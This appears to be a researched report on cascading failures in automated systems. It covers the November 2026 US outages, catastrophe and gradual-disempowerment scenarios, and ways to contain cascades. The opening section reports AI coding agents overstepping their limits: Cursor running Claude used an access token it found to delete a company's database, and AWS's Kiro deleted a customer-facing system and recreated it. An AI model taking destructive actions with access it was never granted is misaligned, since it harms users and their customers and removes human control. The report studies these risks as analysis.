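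### Outages involving AI coding agents

In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that one command could do so much because the token gave access to the customer's whole account and the older interface the agent used deleted data immediately. That interface also made the backups appear to be gone. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in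 nine seconds*. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

This is the best-documented outage that an AI agent has caused on its own. One faulty action directly harmed one victim, whose customers then lost a service, so it was hardly a cascade.

The cause of a second failure is disputed. In December 2025, AWS engineers let its Kiro coding tool change a system that customers use to track their costs. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to Financial Times sources cited in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The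 two explanations are compatible, because such an outage requires both a bad action and a permission that allows it, as was the case at PocketOS.

Hochstein forecast an incident in which agents' failed repairs make an outage worse, but neither case is an example of this. Hochstein expects such an incident because an agent must be very complex to handle many kinds of fault, and that complexity makes its behaviour hard for engineers to understand once it fails.

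### Which models fit the cases

| Case | What the parts had in common | What overloaded | Did it outlast its trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Reactions to the same prices and volumes | The remaining buyers | No, prices recovered while the program was still selling |
| Data centres, 2024 | Similar protection settings | Nothing | Yes, but only because staff had to reconnect by hand |
| AWS | One address record | Lease manager, network settings, health checks | Yes, by almost 12 hours |
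| Cloudflare | One feature file | Login system, during recovery | Yes, by about two and a half hours |
| Waymo | One confirmation rule | Remote workers and the hotline | Unclear, because the power was still out |

The 2024 Virginia event and the main part of the Cloudflare outage were common-mode failures. The AWS outage began as a common-mode failure and then became metastable. Cloudflare's login trouble was a short metastable failure, though engineers spent most of Cloudflare's long recovery restarting services. The flash crash and the Waymo stoppage were mainly overloads.

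The Motter–Lai model gives spare capacity to the parts that carry the traffic, but at AWS, Cloudflare and Waymo, the part that overloaded was one that supervised or restored the others. AWS had working servers that it couldn't assign, and Waymo had working cars waiting for an answer. More servers wouldn't have helped, and more cars would have made things worse.

Protective measures also caused much of the harm. The data centres' counter, AWS's health checks and Waymo's confirmation requests each prevent damage when a fault is small or local, but they caused trouble when a single disturbance triggered many of them at once. This is the same problem as with the identical battery controllers, except that most of these measures disconnect or pause something instead of correcting it too strongly.

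None of the five cases resembles the abrupt collapse of two interdependent networks. The data centres and the Virginia grid come closest, since each needs the other to some extent. But backup power kept the data centres running, so the grid failure didn't cause a loss of computing that affected the grid in turn. The same batteries and generators also let the data centres disconnect from the grid so suddenly.

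Automation stopped only one of the cascades, the flash crash, which was the fastest. People stopped the others, usually by reducing the load or switching off an automatic function, and they had minutes or hours to do it. The final collapse in Spain took 38 seconds, so these successes are little evidence of whether people could stop a cascade that fast.

### What case reports can't show

AWS promises a public summary only when an issue has a broad and significant effect on customers, so it rarely publishes one for a fault that a timeout or an alert engineer stopped after two steps. This selection makes failures seem more likely to spread than they are. Suppose a researcher estimates the branching ratio as before, by dividing the later failures by all failures, but has reports only on cascades that began with one failure and grew to at least 50. The estimate will be at least 49/50, or 0.98,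 even if the true ratio is 0.3.

The same selection hides the cases where safeguards worked. If a safeguard stops 99 faults out of 100, the public record may include only the one it missed. So the five cases can show that a mechanism is real, but not how often it occurs or whether AI has made it more common.

Sometimes nobody records the event as a failure. Power Magazine points out that when a data centre switches to backup power, its log shows no problem because its computers kept running. The grid operator sees a sudden loss of load but not its cause. NERC learned about the counters only by talking to the data centres' owners.

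Incident reports also reflect their writers' interests and blind spots. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. The city documented at least four and considers that an undercount, since its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. Waymo told the regulator where and for how long its cars stopped but claimed confidentiality for those details, so the city can't check whether the longest stops were near fire stations or hospitals. Even with that information, it would be hard to separate delays caused by the cars from those the power cut would have caused anyway.

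## Did AI cause the American outages of November 2026?

The evidence published by early December 2026 doesn't show that an AI system caused any of the outages in the United States in November. AI may have contributed indirectly, by finding so many software flaws that companies rushed to fix them. That explanation is plausible for the outages at banks and at the National Security Agency (NSA), but it doesn't fit the best-documented outage, which grounded flights nationwide on 13 November.

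### What failed

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects most of the explanations in this table. The one for the NSA comes from the office of Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, as *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports.

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email | A months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
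| 13 November | Air traffic communications and radar feeds | A flood of messages on an old network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | An internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures, briefly | A "technology problem" |
| Week of 16 November | An internal NSA network | A botched patch |

Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, and so did Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay.

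At Microsoft, the load overwhelmed servers as they were recovering, much as in the retry storms described earlier. Microsoft gave three causes, but these don't show whether retries kept the overload going. If retries did, the outage was a metastable failure.

### The ground stop

The FAA is moving its telecommunications network from copper lines to fibre. It has converted 3,700 connections and has 1,500 left, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried to install a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The attempt failed, and the technician came back on 13 November.

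FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee what happened next, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026):

1. The main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about.
2. The fault kept the router from being configured properly, but the technician forced the change through.
3. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with signals.

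At about 3:30 pm Eastern time, communications and radar data became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports a flood of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is 200 to 250 a second, which modern equipment can easily handle. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's newer digital equipment kept working while the older systems had trouble.

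Duffy told senators that the router had caused a "loop of data", according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). In such a loop, routers keep forwarding messages that should have stopped. If each message leads to at least one more, the flood lasts until someone breaks the loop.

The recovery fits that description. Investigators traced the flood of traffic to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from both (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*). The FAA then switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. L3Harris hasn't explained why the flood reached centres across the country.

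The ground stop reduced the number of aircraft controllers had to handle while their radar and communications were unreliable, though neither failed completely. Controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. The stop lasted from about 3:54 to 8:15 pm and was the longest since 11 September 2001.

The disruption lasted much longer because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. It affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, though it said the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them.

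The companies and officials involved disagree about what went wrong in El Dorado:

- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre on one line.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, says it isn't a router at all and worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it.
- Duffy blames L3Harris for the configuration and for inadequate monitoring.
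- Bedford blames a bad installation, but also a design flaw that nobody noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time".

These accounts partly overlap, since two devices may be incompatible only in certain configurations. Each account also suits the party that gives it. L3Harris has a $1.7 billion contract to upgrade the network, HPE sells the device, and Duffy and Bedford are asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Bedford's version is close to what Perrow calls a normal accident, in which small faults combine in a way nobody planned for. The flood spread over a backup line, which engineers add for safety.

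AI has no role in any of the four accounts. Ryan reported that, on the evening of the ground stop, officials ruled out SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool, as a cause. That was early to rule anything out, but the flood was later traced to two telecommunications sites, which supports their conclusion. *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Representative Hank Johnson still pressed Bedford on 1 December to make sure that SMART is properly tested.

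A rush to fix security flaws doesn't explain the ground stop either. Bedford has called such router replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff", and the technician had first tried this one more than three weeks earlier. The FAA also had a similar failure in 2009, long before today's AI. It delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris.

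### Who blames what

**Coincidence.** Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were "unrelated" (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, said the incidents had very little in common. The reported causes support their view, since a looping router and a bug at a bank are quite different faults. But organisations under the same pressure can make different mistakes, so different faults don't rule out a shared cause.

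Clayton, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the FBI's deputy director all said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. None of the affected companies or agencies has called its outage an attack, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

**AI-written code.** On 16 November, Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. This could happen because, as Walker describes, engineers now produce code faster than reviewers can check it. Fong-Jones rejected the idea, saying that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. Supporting Mullin's suggestion would require evidence that a particular piece of AI-written code caused a particular outage.

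Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA, in private talks with members of Congress, had blamed the outages on rushed software updates meant to patch flaws found by AI. Warner has made the same argument in public, and a spokesperson for his office linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Representative Jim Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, said only that it was "possible" that faster patching could cause more frequent outages.

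Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check of the Washington Sun story, rates the story's main claim misleading and the broader theory unproven, because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the story. The FAA's explanation clearly contradicts it, but the contradiction with JPMorgan's is weaker because a patch can introduce a software bug, so the two explanations could both be true.

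Several security experts also blame patching. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches". Industry experience is good evidence that rushed patches can break things, but the main evidence that they broke these particular systems is still the anonymous accounts and Warner's office.

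Loose use of "upgrade" and "patch" makes the patching theory seem to explain more than it does. Most of the affected organisations blamed system upgrades that went wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. But not every upgrade is a security patch, and not every security patch fixes a flaw that AI found. The FAA's new router was an upgrade, and no official account describes it as a response to a security flaw. At the hearing on 18 November, administration officials repeatedly cited patching but did not specify that AI had found the flaws.

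### The suspected patching loop

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Attackers have similar tools, so companies are under pressure to install patches quickly. According to Forlini, Bank of America has 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

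As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 0.5% of patches cause a failure. A company that installs 60 patches a month will average about one failure every three months. If it installs 1,200 a month, it will average six failures a month, even though each patch is as safe as before.

Each patch will probably be less safe, because the team has less time to test it. A team with 600 testing hours a month can spend ten hours on each of 60 patches, but only half an hour on each of 1,200. If less testing doubles the failure rate to 1%, the company will have 12 failures a month.

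That is still a chain of effects and not a loop. It becomes a reinforcing loop if failures lead to more failures, for instance because engineers respond to each one with hurried emergency changes. Suppose $N$ patches fail at a rate $f$, each failure leads to $m$ emergency changes, and these fail at a rate $h$. The branching ratio is then $mh$, and the average total is

$$\frac{Nf}{1-mh} \quad \text{for } mh < 1.$$

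With 1,200 patches, a failure rate of 0.5% and ten emergency changes per failure, the totals are:

| Failure rate of emergency changes | Branching ratio | Failures per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 12 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 60 |

The loop adds much harm only if emergency changes are many times riskier than ordinary patches. If they are equally safe, nearly all the harm comes from the number of patches.

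A balancing loop may also limit the problem. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he hopes discoveries will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying flaws. The loop works only if companies remove flaws faster than new code adds them.

Microsoft's figures also can't simply replace the invented ones, because they count flaws fixed, and Microsoft combines many fixes in one monthly update. Customers therefore don't install 1,200 separate patches. Each update changes more code than before, so it can break more things, but failures may have risen by much less than a factor of 20.

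### Were there more outages than usual?

Downdetector, a website where users report problems, received nearly 6 million reports in the United States in the seven days to 16 November. That was the highest weekly total in a year, according to figures Walker obtained from the site's owner, Ookla. But there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

The two figures are compatible, because the first is a count of complaints and a single failure at an email service or a large bank can produce a great many.

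Chance could also explain a cluster. If major outages happen independently at an average rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine, or around six weeks a year, will have three or more.

The 30-day count is some evidence against a large effect from patching. If patching had doubled the rate to ten, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1%. A smaller effect is harder to exclude, because at a rate of seven the chance would be about 8%. Downdetector also depends on public complaints, so it would miss a failure on a classified NSA network or a bad patch that engineers reversed before customers noticed.

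### What would settle the cause

The best evidence about the cause of each outage would be the operator's record of changes, which should show what engineers changed just before the failure and whether the change fixed a security flaw. Investigators would also need to know whether AI had found the flaw or written the fix, and how long the change was tested compared with normal practice. If reversing a rushed patch ended the outage, that would be strong evidence for Warner's explanation, while a record showing no changes for weeks would be strong evidence against it.

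Some of this evidence may soon be available for the ground stop. Bedford's "bad installation" is only a preliminary finding, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). On 2 December the Transportation Department asked its inspector general to investigate how L3Harris had tested, installed and monitored the equipment. Duffy said L3Harris had failed to provide network test logs after the ground stop, which the company disputes, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Engineers could also rebuild the El Dorado connection in a laboratory and remove one suspected fault at a time. If the flood stopped only when they replaced one type of router, that would support L3Harris, whereas stopping it by changing the settings would support Duffy and HPE.

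Even a complete explanation of every outage wouldn't show whether AI has made outages more common. That requires comparing the share of changes that failed before and after AI began finding so many flaws. The comparison has to include the patches that worked, although, as Fong-Jones put it, "No one notices when things go right." If failures double because companies make twice as many changes, the problem is volume, but if the share of changes that fail also rises, testing has probably got worse.

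Comparing companies would also help, because if the theory is right, those that patch fastest should have the most outages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, could collect figures on patching speed and outages from many banks at once. It has already asked lenders about the November outages, according to a source quoted by The Straits Times.

A fair comparison would also count the attacks that patches prevented. Of about 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. So most rushed patches may have fixed flaws that nobody would have exploited, but companies rarely know in advance which ones.

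## Could such a cascade become a global catastrophe?

Nobody has shown that a cascade through automated infrastructure could do permanent damage to the whole world. Several researchers have described how it might happen, but most of their accounts are weakest at the last step, where a severe disruption becomes a loss that people can't repair.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. A month-long worldwide blackout would be a global catastrophe but would not by itself amount to any of the three.

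### Networks that outgrow their controls

Helbing (2013), in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, argues that people have built global networks that they don't understand or control well, and asks whether they have unintentionally created a "global time bomb". Larger systems, denser connections and thinner reserves usually bring benefits at first, but they also make each part affect the others more strongly. Past some point, damage spreads faster than anyone can repair it, even if everyone involved is skilled and means well. In a dense crowd, for example, small pushes add up until people fall and suffocate, although nobody wants to hurt anyone.

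A small simulation of an infection spreading among 2,500 nodes, most of them with four neighbours, illustrates the argument. In each step, a healthy node has a 0.1% chance of becoming infected spontaneously, and each infected neighbour has an 8% chance of infecting it. Infected nodes have a 40% chance of recovering, but each recovery uses 80 units of a shared budget, and each healthy node adds 1 unit per step.

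The published settings show when the budget runs out. If each infection causes $\lambda$ further infections on average, the cost of recovery per healthy node in each step is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 80}{1-\lambda} = \frac{0.08}{1-\lambda}.$$

This exceeds the income of 1 unit once $\lambda$ passes 0.92. The budget then runs out, recovery stops and the infection spreads explosively. So collapse can begin at a branching ratio below 1, which would be safe if repair were free. Repair crews and spare parts are limited in the same way.

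Helbing concludes that people should stop cascades at the beginning, while the damage still looks minor. Kolt and colleagues draw the same lesson from complexity theory and compare early intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. At a branching ratio of 1.5, a cascade that starts with one failure causes 21 failures on average if operators stop it after five further generations, and 171 if they stop it after ten. Kolt and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, because the worst cascades may be ones nobody foresaw. They want rules that regulators can revise as they learn more.

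The simulation shows that recovery can fail as damage grows, but it doesn't show that any real system is close to that point. Helbing's examples include the 2008 financial crisis and the flash crash, and markets recovered from both.

### Many small harms and one shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, whereas most accounts involve a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In this "accumulative" scenario, many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust. Society partly recovers from each one but becomes less able to absorb shocks, until a shock it could once have withstood causes a collapse.

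Later harms could matter most, because each equal increase in the branching ratio enlarges the average cascade by more than the one before. Suppose a society starts at a ratio of 0.5 and five separate harms each add 0.1. The first two harms raise the average cascade from 2 failures to 2.5 and then 3.3, so anyone who judged the danger by them would badly underestimate it. The next two raise the average to 5 and then 10, and the fifth brings the ratio to 1, where the average is no longer finite.

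Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers control large networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets and lead to riots. People no longer trust official information, which slows the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

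In this story the grids fail together because someone attacks them together, so the largest step is a common shock and the cascade comes afterwards. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a regional crisis can quickly become global, but most countries kept their power, food supply and communications running throughout it.

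*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also separates sudden collapses from accumulating harm, with the flash crash as its small-scale example of a sudden one.

### Losing influence without an outage

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that no single person or AI directs. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages their work, and those that automate most outcompete the rest. These companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Shutting one down changes little, because others take over its business. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

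Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop a broader version of this argument:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.
2. AI replaces much of that work, since organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
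3. People lose bargaining power. Strikes stop working, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them automate further.
5. In the end, people can't command enough resources to protect themselves.

This reinforcing loop isn't a cascading failure, because nothing has to stop working. Every power station could keep running and the economy could grow the whole time, so people tracking outages would get no warning from them.

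Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only reinforcing loops. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, which can slow or reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken, because people would have to use political power to defend their economic position while losing both. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would organise before they lose the means to do so. Jedlička doesn't think the outcome is necessarily safe, since fear of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

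### Scenarios and equations

Only Helbing's account includes a simulation, and it models an epidemic. Kasirzadeh and Critch describe scenarios, while Kulveit and colleagues make a verbal argument. As a next step, Kasirzadeh suggests building dynamic models and checking them against historical data.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes economic, political and cultural disempowerment as a "coupled dynamical system", in which a loss in one area destabilises the others. Other recent work models narrower parts of these accounts mathematically. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), an AI system jumps from a safe state to a dangerous one when a parameter passes a critical value. The model assumes that this critical value exists, so it can't be used as evidence that real AI systems have one.

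*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models the links between human ability, data quality and AI capability. In this model, all three decline as people depend more on AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes reasoning and knowledge as supporting each other. When AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, both decline gradually as AI capacity grows, until the stable state disappears at a critical capacity.

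In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's capacity to adapt, $z$, grows when they explore problems themselves and decays when AI does it for them. If they explore at a rate $s$ between 0 and 1, any stable capacity above zero must satisfy

$$z^{\gamma-1}(1-z) = \frac{\rho(1-s)}{\eta s},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, $\rho$ sets the speed of decay, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning depends on existing capacity. Take $\gamma = 2$ and learning four times as fast as decay. The left-hand side can't exceed 0.25, so the equation has a solution only if $s$ is at least 0.5. At that point capacity is half its maximum, and with slightly less exploration it falls all the way to zero.

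Such models show that slowly growing reliance on AI could end in an abrupt loss of ability, if their assumptions hold. Their equations describe only skills and knowledge, so they don't predict what would happen to a power grid or a government.

### From a severe outage to a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to catastrophe into steps, in which a failure starts, spreads, escapes containment, becomes a disaster for civilisation and continues despite every attempt at recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. They point out that connections between systems don't prove that failures will spread along them, and that systems can fail together because of a shared weakness. Model results like the collapse of two interdependent networks apply to real infrastructure only if its dependencies and protections resemble the model's, and even then they don't establish a path to extinction.

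The basic model leaves out repair, so even a total collapse in it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovery with an identity from probability theory. Let $C$ be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, $Q$ the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss if $C$ happens, and $E$ a permanent loss. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

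The last term covers gradual disempowerment. The source gives no values for the terms, but hypothetical ones show how much the first term depends on recovery. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would then have a 99% chance of avoiding permanent loss, the first term is 0.1%. If the chance of avoiding permanent loss is only 90%, the first term is 1%.

If better safeguards prevented nine out of ten recoverable catastrophes but none of the permanent ones, the chance of a catastrophe in the first example would fall from 10% to about 1.1%, while the chance of permanent loss would stay at 0.1%. A long period without disasters would therefore be weak evidence that the worst outcome had become less likely.

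A cascade could also damage the systems needed for recovery. If communications fail, repair crews can't coordinate, and the delay keeps communications down for longer. A country might still have engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they are needed.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional cascade that stops well short of permanent loss. In July 2028, AI agents respond to a cloud outage by moving their work to rival providers, whose own agents mistake the surge for an attack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, which raises electricity demand, so the utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Stranded driverless cars block ambulances, and trading agents cause chaos in the markets. Hundreds of people die, but a market shutdown and repair teams restore some order within days.

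### Restarting a grid without power

Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators can't switch a whole grid back on at once. They begin with the few stations that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric plants, or with power from a neighbouring grid. Then they energise lines one after another and reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand equal at each step. This requires working controls and communications, which run on batteries or generators until the power returns.

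The length of the outage therefore depends on how much of the grid is restored before the batteries that power communications run out. In an invented example, a utility restores 10% of its substations per hour while communications work, and 2% per hour after the batteries run out at eight hours. It restores 80% in the first eight hours and the rest in another ten, for a total of 18 hours. If its staff work half as fast during the first eight hours, they restore only 40% in that time and need 38 hours in total. The outage is then more than twice as long, but still ends within two days.

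Real recoveries have taken anything from hours to months:

| Event | What failed | What restored it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers cut power and disabled remote controls | Crews closed circuit breakers by hand | Up to about 6 hours |
| The shipping company Maersk, June 2017 | Malware disabled most of its computers | Staff improvised, and rebuilt the network from a copy that survived in Ghana | About 10 days |
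| Puerto Rico, September 2017 | A hurricane destroyed much of the grid | Crews and equipment from the US mainland | Nearly 11 months |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | The whole grid shut down | Hydroelectric plants, and power from France and Morocco | Up to 16 hours |

The Iberian grid recovered quickly, partly because the automatic protection that spread the blackout also preserved the generators needed to restore power. Puerto Rico's grid took far longer to recover because the storm had destroyed lines and towers. To cause a comparable delay, a cascade of software failures would have to damage equipment such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or last so long that food and water supplies and public order broke down.

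These recoveries also had help that might not be available in a global failure. Puerto Rico relied on the mainland and Spain on its neighbours. Maersk was lucky that a power cut had taken its Ghana office offline before the malware could reach it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that past recoveries don't guarantee future ones, though a slow recovery doesn't prove that a loss is permanent.

### Losing the skills to work by hand

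Ukraine's crews still knew how to run substations manually, but people who leave such work to AI for years may forget how. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who used AI to find precancerous growths. After 12 weeks, their detection rate without AI had fallen by 21%. In another study the paper cites, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, although pilots' physical flying skills held up well. If grid operators are similar, they could still close a circuit breaker but might misjudge whether it was safe.

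Park and colleagues model this with human capability, $H$, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, $D$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD.$$

The first term is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill, and the second is forgetting. A second equation makes people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate too. In simulations of 100 people, their average capability was above 0.8 when the AI's capability was below 0.8, but it was 0.59 when the AI reached 0.85 and 0.16 when the AI reached 0.9. Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis, because the evidence so far supports the rates of forgetting but not the sudden drop.

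They also claim that the loss is practically irreversible, even if the AI disappears. Their equation supports this only weakly. Without AI, capability takes about $4.6/\alpha$ to rise from zero to a half. With complete delegation, it takes about $4.6/\beta$ to fall from 1 to 0.01. In their fit to school mathematics scores, $\alpha$ is 0.013 and $\beta$ is 0.004, so regaining half the ability would take about a third as long as losing nearly all of it.

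Relearning could still come too late, since an operator who needs weeks of practice can do little before the backup batteries run out. A very reliable AI controller could also leave its operators least prepared to take over, because people have little reason to relearn a skill while the AI works. In another simulation, with AI capability at 0.9, human capability settled at 0.13 if the AI never failed and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

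### What experts expect

Some expert assessments identify cascades as a concern without estimating their probability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers failures that spread and compound among AI agents, and concludes that no single party can detect and limit them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) combines a literature review with six interviews, which it describes as illustrations rather than primary evidence.

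Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated the risks they knew most about, read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers. Cascading failures fall under multi-agent risks, one of the survey's 24 categories. The experts didn't judge this category to be among the five most severe, but for every category, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 5%, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

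"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, and a long blackout in a rich country could too, even if engineers repaired everything within weeks. Probability estimates depend heavily on the definition. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

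They describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Two experts who gave the same number may have imagined different harms, one a financial loss and the other a war. The percentages for different categories can't be added together, because a single event, such as a cyberattack that sets off a cascade among AI agents, could count towards several categories.

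## What makes large cascades rarer or shorter?

Suppose $F$ faults start in a year, each leads to $1/(1-\lambda)$ failures on average, including itself, and each failure takes $T$ hours to repair. The total, in hours of failure per year, is

$$\frac{FT}{1-\lambda}.$$

Lowering the branching ratio $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves this total, as would preventing half of all initial faults or repairing everything twice as fast. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the total by only an eighth. Measures against spread therefore help most on the few days when faults already spread easily.

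### Lowering the chance of spread

Cutting links confines an outbreak to the segment where it starts, as the calculation for fleets of AI agents showed. Power grids provide some evidence that this works. The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but Quebec largely escaped. Its links to neighbouring grids mainly use direct current, which doesn't pass on swings in frequency.

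The drawback of dividing a network into segments is that a segment in trouble gets less help. Texas has only small links to its neighbours, so it could import little power during the winter storm of February 2021, when more than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity. Isolated segments also can't share reserves. If ten isolated regions must each cover the loss of a 500-megawatt power station, they need 5,000 megawatts of reserves in total. If they are connected and only one station fails at a time, they need only 500. This is one reason the best number of links is rarely zero, as in the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues.

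Operators can also use different AI models. In these hypothetical cases, the first model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and half the operators switch to a second model.

| Models in use | Chance that all operators fail | Chance that at least some fail | Average share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two equally good, independent models | 0.01% | 2% | 1% |
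| Two independent models, the second three times as likely to fail | 0.03% | 4% | 2% |
| Two equally good models that share half their failures | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |

Using different AI models instead of one replaces rare total failures with more frequent partial ones. Adding a second model makes a total failure much less likely even if that model is clearly worse, although the average harm then doubles. Most of the benefit disappears if the models share many of their weaknesses.

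Models from different companies can also become unavailable for the same reason. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reports in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models, citing US export controls. All but one of the leading AI providers that EU financial firms use are headquartered outside the EU. A European bank that used models from two American companies would have some protection against a faulty update to one of them, but little against a broad export ban.

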